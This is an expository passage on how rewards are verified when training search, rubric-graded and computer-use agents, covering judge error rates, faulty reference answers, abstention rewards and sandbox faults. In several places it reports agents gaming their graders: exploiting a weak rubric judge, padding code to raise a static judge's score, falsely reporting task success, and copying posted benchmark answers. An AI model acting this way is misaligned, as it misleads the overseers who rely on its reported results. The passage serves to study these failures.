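When a wrong answer scores 0.67, GRPO can magnify the error. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight gives the wrong date and gets that score, while the other seven score 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the reward, so the wrong date gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would. If one of the other seven finds the right date and scores 1, it gets +2.14 and the wrong date still gets +1.24.

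Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, compared F1 with a model's verdicts on 1,176 answers and found that F1 gave credit to some wrong answers and none to some correct ones. The wrong answer "Laurel McGraw Wagner" scored 0.67 against the reference "Lauren McGraw Wagner". The correct answer "Second" scored 0 against "2", and "56,000" scored 0 against "56000". Small details of normalisation can decide the reward, since the last pair would have matched if the program had deleted the comma.

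Matching rules reject correct answers more often in some subjects than in others. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. In mathematics, their precision is at least 99%, so they rarely accept a wrong answer. F1, by contrast, gives wrong answers partial credit by design.

### Using a model as the judge

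A third option is to give a language model the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Wan and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions using live web search. The agent could take up to ten turns per question, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each. One version received F1 as its reward, and the other received a 0 or 1 from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model. Everything else was the same. They ran each version three times and tested it on questions from ten benchmarks, using the stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash to grade the answers as correct or incorrect.

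The agent trained with the judge did clearly better than the one trained with F1, but the paper shows this only as learning curves. The paper's headline gain, from 61.4% to 71.1% of test questions answered correctly, also includes the effects of a different training algorithm, harder and cleaner training questions, and a rule that lets the agent continue after an error during testing. That rule accounts for 1.2 points, and the other changes helped too, so replacing F1 contributed less than the remaining 8.5 points. The paper reports no effect of the judge on training stability.

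Since the training judge and the test judge are both Gemini models, the agent might have learned to satisfy preferences they share. Two checks make this less likely. Using GPT-5-Nano, from a different company, as the training judge made no clear difference to performance, and the researchers checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts themselves and found strong agreement. The two Gemini models disagreed on 28 of 1,176 answers. The researchers decided the cheaper one was wrong on 15 of these, rejecting 11 correct answers and accepting four wrong ones. This comparison can't reveal errors that both models made.

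Judges are less reliable on some other tasks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a rule had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. That gives the model a J of 0.50 and the rule a J of 0.90. Whether to use a judge therefore depends on the model and the type of answer. A cheap model seems able to tell whether two short names or dates mean the same thing, though a policy may also learn phrases that its judge wrongly accepts, as a later section describes.

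### Faulty questions and references

Even a judge that compares answers perfectly will give wrong rewards if the reference answer is wrong or out of date. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used a 72-billion-parameter model to look for defects in the training questions of Search-R1, an earlier search agent. The model flagged 20.64% of the questions.

The largest group, 12.75% of all questions, has answers that change over time. For India's rank among the world's economies, the reference is "seventh", while the audit gives "fourth" as the current answer. Another 4.71% are unclear, and 2.82% have a factual error in the reference. For the name of the monkey in *The Lion King*, the reference is "Kwaheri", so an agent that correctly answers "Rafiki" gets no reward. The remaining 0.36% mix languages, for example by pairing a Spanish question with an English reference.

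These percentages are not false-negative rates. Search-R1 searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its reference answers are about as old, so an agent that reports what it finds may match an outdated reference. On the live web, the same agent would find the current answer and lose the reward.

Some questions have several valid answers but only one reference. Wan and colleagues cite a question about where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed. The reference is the island of Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and a national park. When they had a model remove questions with missing answers, wrong references or unclear wording, it discarded 62% of their original training questions and 39% of a harder set. Both figures are far higher than the 21% in the Search-R1 audit. The two audits used different models, criteria and collections of questions, and each relied on a model's judgment,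 so neither establishes how common flawed questions are.

Zhang, He and colleagues blame faulty references for a collapse in Search-R1's training. In public training logs, Search-R1's reward became erratic and fell sharply after about 160 steps, while the reward in their own system rose smoothly. But the two runs also used different documents and task sequences, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the references. The choice of algorithm also matters. In their tests, two versions of Search-R1 trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 52.6% with PPO and 39.7% with GRPO. Their own smooth run used F1 as its reward, which suggests that F1's errors alone need not make training unstable.

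To avoid faulty reference answers, their system generates about 3,600 encyclopedia-style documents on fictional people, places and organisations, and derives some 41,000 questions from the facts that connect them. Before using a connection, it runs 15 search queries and requires at least five to return the right document. Every question should then have an answer that the agent can find and that will not go out of date.

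### Right answers without research

An agent can also get the right answer without searching. In tests by Zhang, He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.1% of questions correctly without any search, averaged over seven common benchmarks, and 40.8% on one of them, TriviaQA. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 32.6% and 52.7%. These correct answers include both lucky guesses and facts the model remembered from its original training. Asking about invented facts prevents recall but not guessing. If the aim is to teach the model to search, a reward for a guessed or recalled answer is a false positive that reinforces skipping the search.

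Wang and colleagues checked agents trained with exact match alone for three faults: answering without a search, repeating a query, and sending an invalid one. For an agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model, 23.4% of attempts at test questions had at least one of these faults. These attempts gave a correct answer 19.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the others, so they produced about a tenth of the agent's correct answers. The share given without any search must be smaller, since that tenth covers all three faults. For the 7-billion-parameter version, 17.4% of faulty attempts and 56.9% of the rest were correct. Some researchers reward the search itself to correct such habits, which a later section covers.

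If someone has posted a benchmark's questions and answers online, an agent with live search may also find the page and copy the answer. Exact match and a reference-based judge will both accept the copied answer because it is correct. Only a check of the pages the agent opened could reveal the copying. Such copying makes test scores overstate the agent's research ability, and during training it leads to the agent being rewarded for looking for answer lists.

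Search results also change as websites and rankings change. Two attempts in the same GRPO group could send the same query and receive different pages. If only one page contains the answer, the successful attempt gets a positive advantage partly through luck. The same policy may also earn a different average reward a month later, even if the questions and the verifier stay the same. A fixed collection of documents removes this source of variation and is cheaper. According to Zhang, He and colleagues, one pass over 30,000 questions with eight attempts each takes about 720,000 search calls, which would cost more than $500 on a commercial service. But the collection slowly goes out of date, and it gives the agent no practice with the live web.

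### Guessing and abstaining

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, an agent never gains by admitting that it doesn't know. A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, while abstaining gets 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance is worth making. F1 can also reward hedging. If an agent thinks that Paris and Lyon are equally likely, choosing one scores 0.5 on average, but answering "Paris, Lyon" scores 0.67 whichever is right.

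In principle, a fixed reward r for abstaining should make an agent answer only when its chance of success, p, is greater than r. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches Wikipedia. With a reward of 0.05, the agent should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of success, but when it was trained by reinforcement learning from the start, it abstained on 99.9% of questions.

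The researchers attribute this to refusing being easier than searching. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably contributed. If seven attempts in a group give wrong answers and one abstains, the abstention also gets an advantage of +2.65, however small its reward. Once the agent abstains on every attempt, it gets no learning signal to start answering again.

Training was more stable when the agent first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model. The table below converts the results, averaged over three benchmarks, into outcomes per 1,000 questions.

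| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| 0.2 on every question | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| 0.6 on every question | 438 | 421 | 141 |
| Adjusted to each question | 529 | 192 | 279 |

The last row is the researchers' own method. They first measure how often an agent trained without abstention answers each question correctly, treating any rate below 5% as 5%. If that rate is p, the basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p^0.2, which is 0.45 for the hardest questions and 0.13 for those the agent gets right half the time. With this reward, answering is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 25%. Another adjustment lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent abstains less often.

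Compared with no reward for abstaining, this method gives 23 fewer correct answers and 157 fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about 15% as much harm as a correct one does good. The method also gives 41 more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining, with almost the same number of wrong ones. But the exponent of 0.2 was the best of five settings on these same benchmarks, so the advantage may be smaller on new questions.

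Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable effects. When they made up 30% of the data, the agent trained from the start abstained on 52% of test questions, while the one that had first learned from examples abstained on only 2%.

### Grading reports with a rubric

A research report has no single correct wording to compare with, so it is graded with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for the particular question. A judge model decides which criteria the report meets. Suppose the rubric for a question about a medicine lists three: stating the maximum dose (weight 5), naming the main side effect (weight 3), and not recommending the medicine for children (weight 2). A report that meets every criterion except naming the side effect earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

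A wrong reward can come from the judge or from the rubric. The judge makes an error if it accepts a report that gives only a dose when the criterion asks for the dose and its source. The rubric is at fault if it has no penalty for invented facts, because even a perfect judge will then give full marks to a report that contains them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly withheld it on 6.8%, measured against the panel's majority. The strong judge's figures were 4.8% and 3.2%.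 These are shares of all verdicts, so they are lower than the false-positive and false-negative rates used to calculate J.

The researchers checked the policy every 25 training steps. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, the rejected share of newly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

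The share could rise even if the policy did not exploit the judge. When a policy stops making real progress, a judge with a constant error rate still credits some new criteria by mistake, and those mistakes make up more of the new credits. But constant error rates could not explain why the weak judge's average reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a broader measure, the *overclaim fraction*, the fraction of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. It covers all criteria, so a slowdown in new credits doesn't distort it in the same way.

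The two judges in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues made similar kinds of errors, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the one required.

Using a strong judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went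 to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. This could explain why the model learned to add material, though the researchers did not test this by changing the weights. The panel may also be biased, and each setting had only one training run. The models answered without searching, so the rates may differ for research reports, where a judge must also check whether the cited pages support the claims.

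Rubrics seem to work better when their writers have a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which policies trained on such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without one. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the policy to adapt to one fixed list, but it cannot add a penalty missing from the rubric.

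## How are browser and computer-use tasks graded, and where does the grading fail?

The result of a browser or computer-use task is a changed state, such as a saved form, an edited file or a placed order, rather than a written answer like a search agent's. The agent's closing message is only its own account of that state. A verifier can inspect the state directly with a script or have a model judge it from screenshots.

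### One task, two verifiers

Suppose an agent has to change the delivery address on a shop account to 14 Mill Lane. When the agent stops, a script looks up the account in the shop's database and gives a reward of 1 if the address matches the expected one. For other tasks, a script might read a file or the URL of the open page. Someone who knows where the application keeps its data has to write each script.

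A *vision-language judge* is a model that reads the instruction, the agent's actions and some screenshots, then decides whether the agent completed the task. It needs only these inputs, so the same judge can grade any task.

If the shop abbreviates the address to "14 Mill Ln" when saving it, the script wrongly gives a reward of 0 because the text doesn't match, even though the change is correct. The judge would probably accept it. Now suppose the agent types the new address and clicks "Save", but the shop rejects the form because it's missing a postcode, and the error message is outside the visible part of the page. The agent reports success. The new address is still on the screen, so the judge may accept the attempt, while the script finds the old address in the database and correctly gives 0.

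A script also misses whatever it doesn't check. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) describes an agent on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr that placed the correct order but sometimes then placed another. A script that checks only whether the right order exists would reward this. The paper's grader also uses an audit log of changes to the site, which shows the extra order.

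### How often scripts are wrong

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2026) compared grading scripts with a strong judge, OpenAI's Codex agent, on about 1,000 recorded attempts. The two disagreed on 71. A human reviewer who didn't know which verdict came from which grader agreed with the judge on 48 of these and with the script on 23. The scripts were therefore wrong on about 5% of attempts and the judge on about 2%, not counting attempts that both graded wrongly.

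On AgentRewardBench, a set of agents' attempts at web tasks labeled by experts, grading scripts rejected 44% of the attempts that the experts considered successful, and 16% of the attempts they accepted were failures. One cause is that a task can have valid outcomes that the script doesn't list. Scripts can also break when an application changes its layout or internal data format.

The expert labels also depend on how success is defined. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used their own guidelines to re-examine 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes, and judged eight of them failures.

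### How often judges are wrong

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of judges. They had agents from four model families carry out tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and discarded attempts spoiled by network failures or blocked pages. Three people labelled each remaining attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final set has 1,019 attempts of up to 100 steps, 43% of them successful. For each attempt, the 27 judges read the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning.

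The hard set is a subset of 284 attempts, most of which the annotators had disagreed on. Of the 284 attempts, 70% are failures. The table gives both error rates for six of the judges.

| Judge | Full set: false positives / false negatives | Hard set: false positives / false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% / 8.9% | 30.3% / 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% / 2.5% | 54.5% / 9.3% |
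| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% / 19.1% | 35.4% / 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% / 3.2% | 82.8% / 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% / 0.2% | 98.5% / 1.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% / 13.4% | 42.4% / 33.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy on both sets. Its 69.7% on the hard set is no better than it would have scored by rejecting every attempt, and the average judge scored 52%. These cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the rates don't apply to ordinary attempts.

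Even at the full-set rates, many rewards are wrong when an agent rarely succeeds. If the agent completes 10% of its tasks, Opus 4.8 would accept about 91 successes and 100 failures per 1,000 attempts, so more than half of the rewarded attempts would be failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o have almost the same J on the full set, 0.68 and 0.66, but Haiku rejects more successes and GPT-4o accepts more failures.

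Every judge's most common error is accepting an unfinished task, which accounts for two-thirds of all the judges' errors. Sun, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to judges relying more on the agent's text than on the screenshots. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the selection of screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a percentage point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness in its output.

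The test shows that earlier screenshots added little, but it doesn't show that the judges ignored the screen, because all the screenshot selections described kept the final screen. The text also contains real evidence, such as what the agent typed into a form. Still, an agent that wrongly reports success can easily mislead a judge that relies on the text.

Combining judges helped little because they tend to fail on the same attempts. A majority vote of three top judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. Rerunning a judge with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. These changes matter more in training than in an average score. If each verdict had an independent 7% chance of changing, 44% of groups of eight attempts would have at least one changed verdict. The real share should be lower because the changes are probably concentrated in borderline attempts.

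Cost also limits the choice of judge. Sun, Cheng and colleagues estimate that a modest training run with 51,200 verdicts would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small judge they trained. They first trained it on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on, then used reinforcement learning on failures that looked like successes. Its false-positive rate fell from 40.1% to 14.0%, but its false-negative rate rose from 1.1% to 13.4%.

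The best judges disagree with the benchmarks' scripts on about a quarter of desktop attempts. Sun, Cheng and colleagues mainly blame lenient judges, though they note that the scripts have errors too. The blind review in *SeekJudge* found the judge right in about two-thirds of such disagreements, but it used different attempts and a more thorough judge. Disagreement with a script is therefore a poor measure of a judge's error rate unless someone checks the disputed cases.

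*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) is smaller and covers only Ubuntu. It has 272 hand-labelled attempts of fewer than 25 steps, and tests seven open models with different prompts. General vision-language models judged better than models trained for computer use. The best results came from an ensemble that relies on unanimous votes. Of the attempts it accepted, 89.8% were successes, and of those it rejected, 93.3% were failures. These figures would imply a false positive rate of about 11% and a false negative rate of about 6% if the ensemble ruled on every attempt, but they can't be converted this way if it left split votes undecided.

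### Designing a stricter judge

Rosset and colleagues built a judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier, around four rules:

- It writes a rubric of specific, non-overlapping criteria from the task alone, before it sees the attempt. Otherwise the model tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did.
- It gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes or no for whether the user got the result.
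- It distinguishes the agent's mistakes from obstacles outside its control, and does not penalise one early obstacle again at every later step.
- It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for that criterion. Evidence from the middle of a long attempt can then count.

A further pass looks for actions the user didn't request, such as adding a warranty to a purchase. The researchers compared the system with two earlier judges. WebVoyager reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge reads the action history and a few relevant screenshots. The table shows their errors in judging whether the user got the result.

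| Judge and underlying model | 140 attempts, in-house labels: false positives / false negatives | 106 attempts, outside labels: false positives / false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 60% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 28% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 40% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 26% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 8% / 31% |

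Upgrading the underlying model made the older judges stricter, but they also rejected more correct attempts. The new design has the fewest false positives, although it still rejects almost a third of successes. Its agreement with the outside labels, corrected for chance, was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with one another was between 0.53 and 0.57.

The outside labels are the fairer test because the researchers used the in-house set while developing the system. But the accuracy figures imply that only about 18 of those 106 attempts succeeded, so the 31% is a rough estimate. The annotators also saw the system's rubric before judging, which could have raised their agreement with it.

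### Judges as the source of training reward

Wan, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge can replace grading scripts in training. Their judge, SeekJudge, is a 9-billion-parameter model that writes a timeline of the attempt, then chooses screenshots and asks a focused question about each. They chose this design because an existing judge, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, did worse when shown more screenshots at once. Even when the decisive screenshot was always included, adding others from the same attempt lowered the share of accepted attempts that were successes from 56% to 45%.

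They trained two models with GRPO on tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. The reward came from scripts, SeekJudge or one of two earlier judges. They trained each model separately on tasks in Chrome, tasks in Impress (a presentation program) and operating-system tasks. Scripts graded all the test tasks. The last column shows how much the pass rate on the training tasks rose over 75 steps, first according to the reward and then according to the scripts.

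| Training reward | Test success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success, Qwen3-VL-8B | Rise in pass rate by the reward / by scripts, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 22.9% | 30.2% | 16.0 / 16.0 points |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 30.1 / 5.1 points |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 7.9 / 5.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 13.7 / 9.5 points |

Agents trained with SeekJudge outscored agents trained with the scripts by an average of 3.3 percentage points on test tasks, with an estimated standard error of 1.15. The script-trained agents had higher success on the training tasks, which suggests that they learned habits that carried over less well to the test tasks. With CUAJudge, script grading did not confirm most of the apparent progress. Script errors could explain some of that gap, but Qwen3-VL-8B's low test score suggests that most of the unconfirmed progress was not real.

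The comparison favours SeekJudge in one respect, because it gave graded scores and credit for individual steps while the scripts gave only 0 or 1. When the researchers reduced its scores to 0 or 1 for UI-TARS on Impress, SeekJudge still reached 35.9%, compared with 30.4% for the script. SeekJudge also depended partly on the scripts, because the researchers had calibrated its scores with script verdicts on about 1,000 attempts. In the same Impress setting, a calibration that used no attempts from these training tasks reached 36.5%, compared with 38.8% for the usual one. Each domain had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so SeekJudge's advantage might not hold on a broader set.

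A much simpler judge also produced gains. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained a UI-TARS agent with PPO, using Qwen2-VL-7B to assign rewards. The judge received only the instruction and the final screenshot. The researchers measured its error rates on separate tasks and trained the agent with either its raw verdict or a corrected one, (verdict − false-positive rate) / J, where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A later section examines the theory behind such corrections.

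| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdict, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected verdict, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdict, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdict, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

All four trained versions improved on the original agent, including on OSWorld. The paper's conclusion wrongly states that raw verdicts slightly reduced performance there. The OSWorld improvement is surprising because, on Linux, the judge accepted about 25% of failures and rejected 52% of successes, a J of only 0.23.

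The correction added an average of 5.1 points with separate agents for each system, but only 1.6 with a single agent. It is also unclear why the correction helped. The formula only shifts and rescales the reward, turning a Linux verdict of 1 into +3.3 and a verdict of 0 into −1.1. It doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, and GRPO's normalisation within each group would cancel the change. With PPO, the new scale may have affected training.

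Chance could also explain differences of this size, because the table gives a single figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs. That variation can be large. When Sahu and Pandey trained an agent five times to click a filter it had been missing, its success rates on new attempts were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. They estimate that with this much variation, a single-run improvement of the size typically reported in this field would point in the wrong direction about a third of the time.

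### Verifiers that act

A recording shows only what the agent displayed. A verifier that can operate the application could reload the account page in the address example and find the old address still there. According to Wan, Zhang and colleagues, two systems, ProRe and VAGEN, probe the live environment this way after the agent finishes.

*The Verification Horizon* describes an interactive judge for websites that a coding agent has built. A planning model reads the request and information about the page, then writes a full list of clicks, scrolls and form entries in one pass. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the results. Another model scores the recording and the source code against a checklist. The Qwen Team chose a fixed list because a fully autonomous tester would cost more and its mistakes would compound. But the list can't change if an early click opens an unexpected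 page.

The team compared this interactive judge with two static ones, called visual and hybrid, as rewards in reinforcement learning. The static judges receive screenshots and code but never operate the page. With these, the model learned to write increasingly long styling code and scripts, which raised its reward. With the interactive judge, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team concludes that runtime behaviour is harder to inflate than source code. However, the interactive judge also receives the code, so padding could in principle still raise the reward, and the result comes only from training curves.

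The static judge had looked reliable before training because its ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, depending on the model used as judge. But that ranking averaged over hundreds of pages, which can hide many individual errors, and the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between individual pages.

In another test, the team generated four answers per task and used the interactive judge to choose which ones to train on. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team doesn't report the same test with a static judge, which might have produced some of the same gain.

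Interactive verification is riskier when the application holds real data. Reloading a page is usually harmless, but clicking a "Place order" button to test it submits a real order. The verifier then has to run on a separate copy of the application or use only actions that change nothing.

### Live websites and shared accounts

A live website can change after someone writes the grading script, so a stored answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive, can go out of date, as the references for search questions do. A judge with no stored answer avoids this problem, but it can still make an error if it relies on its own outdated knowledge instead of the page.

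Login walls, bot-detection tests, and sold-out products can also stop agents. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it has not achieved the user's goal, so an outcome reward gives it 0, the same as an agent that chose the wrong product. The Universal Verifier's separate score for the agent's work distinguishes these cases. Failures of the sandbox itself call for different treatment, which the next section covers.

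Parallel attempts can interfere when they share an account. Suppose eight agents use the same login for a task that involves changing the account's address. If one succeeds, a script that checks the database afterwards may reward all eight, which leaves the group with no learning signal. If another agent restores the old address before the check, the script rejects a correct attempt. A screenshot of the right address doesn't show a judge which agent saved it. Separate accounts prevent most of this, but attempts can still compete for the last item in stock.

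Agents can't take back some actions, such as sending a message or paying for an order. Even a canceled order may leave a record that affects the next attempt. Training needs many attempts from the same starting point, so Sahu and Pandey use copies of five websites, including LinkedIn and Shopify, with a frozen clock and a database that they reset before each attempt. The copies also give the grading script access to data that a real site wouldn't expose. But someone has to build and update each copy, and an agent trained on it may struggle when the real site changes.

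## What happens when the environment fails instead of the agent?

An *environment fault* is a failure of the sandbox, the network or the grading system that the agent did not cause. Suppose an agent is placing an order on a copy of a shop's website and the server goes down. The grading script finds no order and gives 0, just as it would if the agent had forgotten to place one. Training then makes every action in that attempt less likely, although the same actions might have earned a 1 on a working server.

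### How a fault becomes a reward

If a coding agent's container crashes before the agent submits, the grader has no patch to test and the attempt earns 0. A slow machine can also lead to a 0, because commands take so long that the attempt reaches its time limit. If an environment variable (a named setting that programs read when they start) is wrong, the agent may still submit a correct patch, but the verifier then runs under the wrong configuration and rejects it.

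An environment fault can also raise the reward. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu et al., 2026) describes the training of iCoder-27B, a model that writes circuit designs and programs for graphics processors. Some circuit simulations stopped before finishing their checks and printed neither a pass nor a failure. The system at first counted these runs as successes, so it rewarded designs that had not been fully tested. It now requires an explicit pass. In other cases, the test program failed before it reached the design because an input file was missing or the simulator was the wrong version.

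Long trajectories are more exposed to environment faults because each step is another chance for something to break. If every step has an independent 0.2% chance of a fault, about 2% of 10-step attempts are affected, 18% of 100-step attempts and 33% of 200-step attempts. Training can increase this exposure by making attempts longer, even if the sandboxes are as reliable as before. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. After the second stage, its test attempts most often took 120 to 140 turns, whereas the earlier version tended to submit sooner.

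Under GRPO, the harm an environment fault does depends on how the other attempts in the group score. In a group of eight, a crash scored as 0 changes nothing if the other seven attempts fail. If they all succeed, the crash becomes the group's only failure and gets an advantage of −2.65. Crashes scored as failures can therefore do the most damage on tasks the policy has already mastered.

### The KAT-Coder audit

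The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives the most detailed account of such faults. When the developers trained the previous version of the model, training often crashed, and even more often the reward rose only slowly. They first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting its settings and trying new variants. They discovered that many of the failures came from the environment only after they had increased the number of training samples and added closer supervision. The individual faults were often rare and hard to reproduce.

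In an audited sample of early trajectories, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The report describes two large sources of error, each with a rate of 6% to 7%.

The first was full disks, which happened because training fetched many large container images at once. At peak times the disks were about 95% full, and the machines were deleting old files almost continuously. Sandboxes became so slow that 6% to 7% of all attempts timed out and were invalid. The developers changed the system to remove images early if it was unlikely to need them again. Disk use fell to about 60%, and the share of attempts lost this way fell below 1%.

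The second was a bug in the developers' own framework. Variables set while a remote sandbox was starting could override the system's configuration, so some verifiers read the wrong values. This corrupted the verifier's output on 6% to 7% of samples and, according to the report, effectively flipped their rewards. After a fix, the rate fell below 1%.

The error rate across all types of fault dropped from roughly 16% to below 2%, and collapses became about ten times rarer. If faults affect attempts independently, 75% of groups of eight contain at least one affected attempt at a 16% error rate, compared with 15% of groups at a 2% rate.

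This before-and-after account cannot prove that the repairs caused the improvement, because the developers also changed other parts of training and the new version had a gateway that removed tokenisation drift (a mismatch between the tokens the model wrote and those it was trained on, which a later section covers). The report doesn't give the number of collapses before or after. A controlled test would train the same model twice, once on repaired sandboxes and once with the old faults put back.

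It is also unclear from the account which fault mattered most. A timeout removes a usable result, whereas a corrupted verifier can reward a wrong one. If the verifier had flipped 6.5% of verdicts at random, J would still have been 0.87, and that much noise seems too mild to explain a collapse. But the bug affected only some verifiers, so its errors may have recurred on the same tasks. The 16% is also not the share of wrong rewards, because an attempt can encounter a fault and still get the correct score.

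*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in agents trained on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday applications. Before the team made the environment reliable, training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed. Comparable runs reached 73% to 74% afterwards. The repairs included memory limits for each worker process, automatic replacement of unhealthy workers, and stricter separation between attempts. The researchers can't say how much of the gain came from fewer false failures and how much from fewer lost attempts, and these runs were not a controlled comparison either. Still, the difference of more than 25 points is larger than the effect of any single training choice they tested.

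### Scoring, retrying or excluding

A group of eight attempts might contain two successes, four real failures and two crashes. If the trainer scores the crashes as failures, each success gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the other six attempts, including the crashes, gets −0.58.

If the trainer excludes the crashes before normalising, two of the remaining six attempts succeed. Each success gets an advantage of √(4/2) = +1.41, each real failure gets −√(2/4) = −0.71, and the crashed attempts have no effect. Excluding the crashes makes the advantage for successes smaller but no less accurate, because success is more common among the attempts that didn't crash.

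The order of these operations matters. Suppose the trainer calculates the advantages with the crashes scored as 0, then leaves the crashes out of the update. The two successes still get +1.73 each and the four failures −0.58 each, so the remaining advantages add up to +1.15 instead of zero, because the false failures lowered the average that the other attempts are compared with. Pu and colleagues therefore exclude faulty attempts before normalising.

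Giving each crashed attempt the average reward of the others is also flawed. Yang and colleagues point out that this keeps the mean but shrinks the standard deviation, which inflates the advantages of the valid attempts. In the example, successes would get +1.63 and failures −0.82. The iCoder system instead removes crashed attempts from the mean, the standard deviation and the count that divides the loss. It uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, so successes would get +1.29 and failures −0.65. A group with fewer than two valid attempts contributes nothing.

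A retry takes little compute when only the grading fails, because the agent's finished work still exists. iCoder-27B writes its whole answer in one response, so the system can grade the same text again. Amazon's trainer similarly retries when it detects a grading failure. If a sandbox crashes in the middle of a long attempt, however, the agent's files are lost. The trainer can start again from the beginning or resume from a saved copy of the sandbox, if it has one. Resuming wastes less work, but the copy must restore any running processes as well as the files, or the agent will continue in an environment that no longer matches what it has seen.

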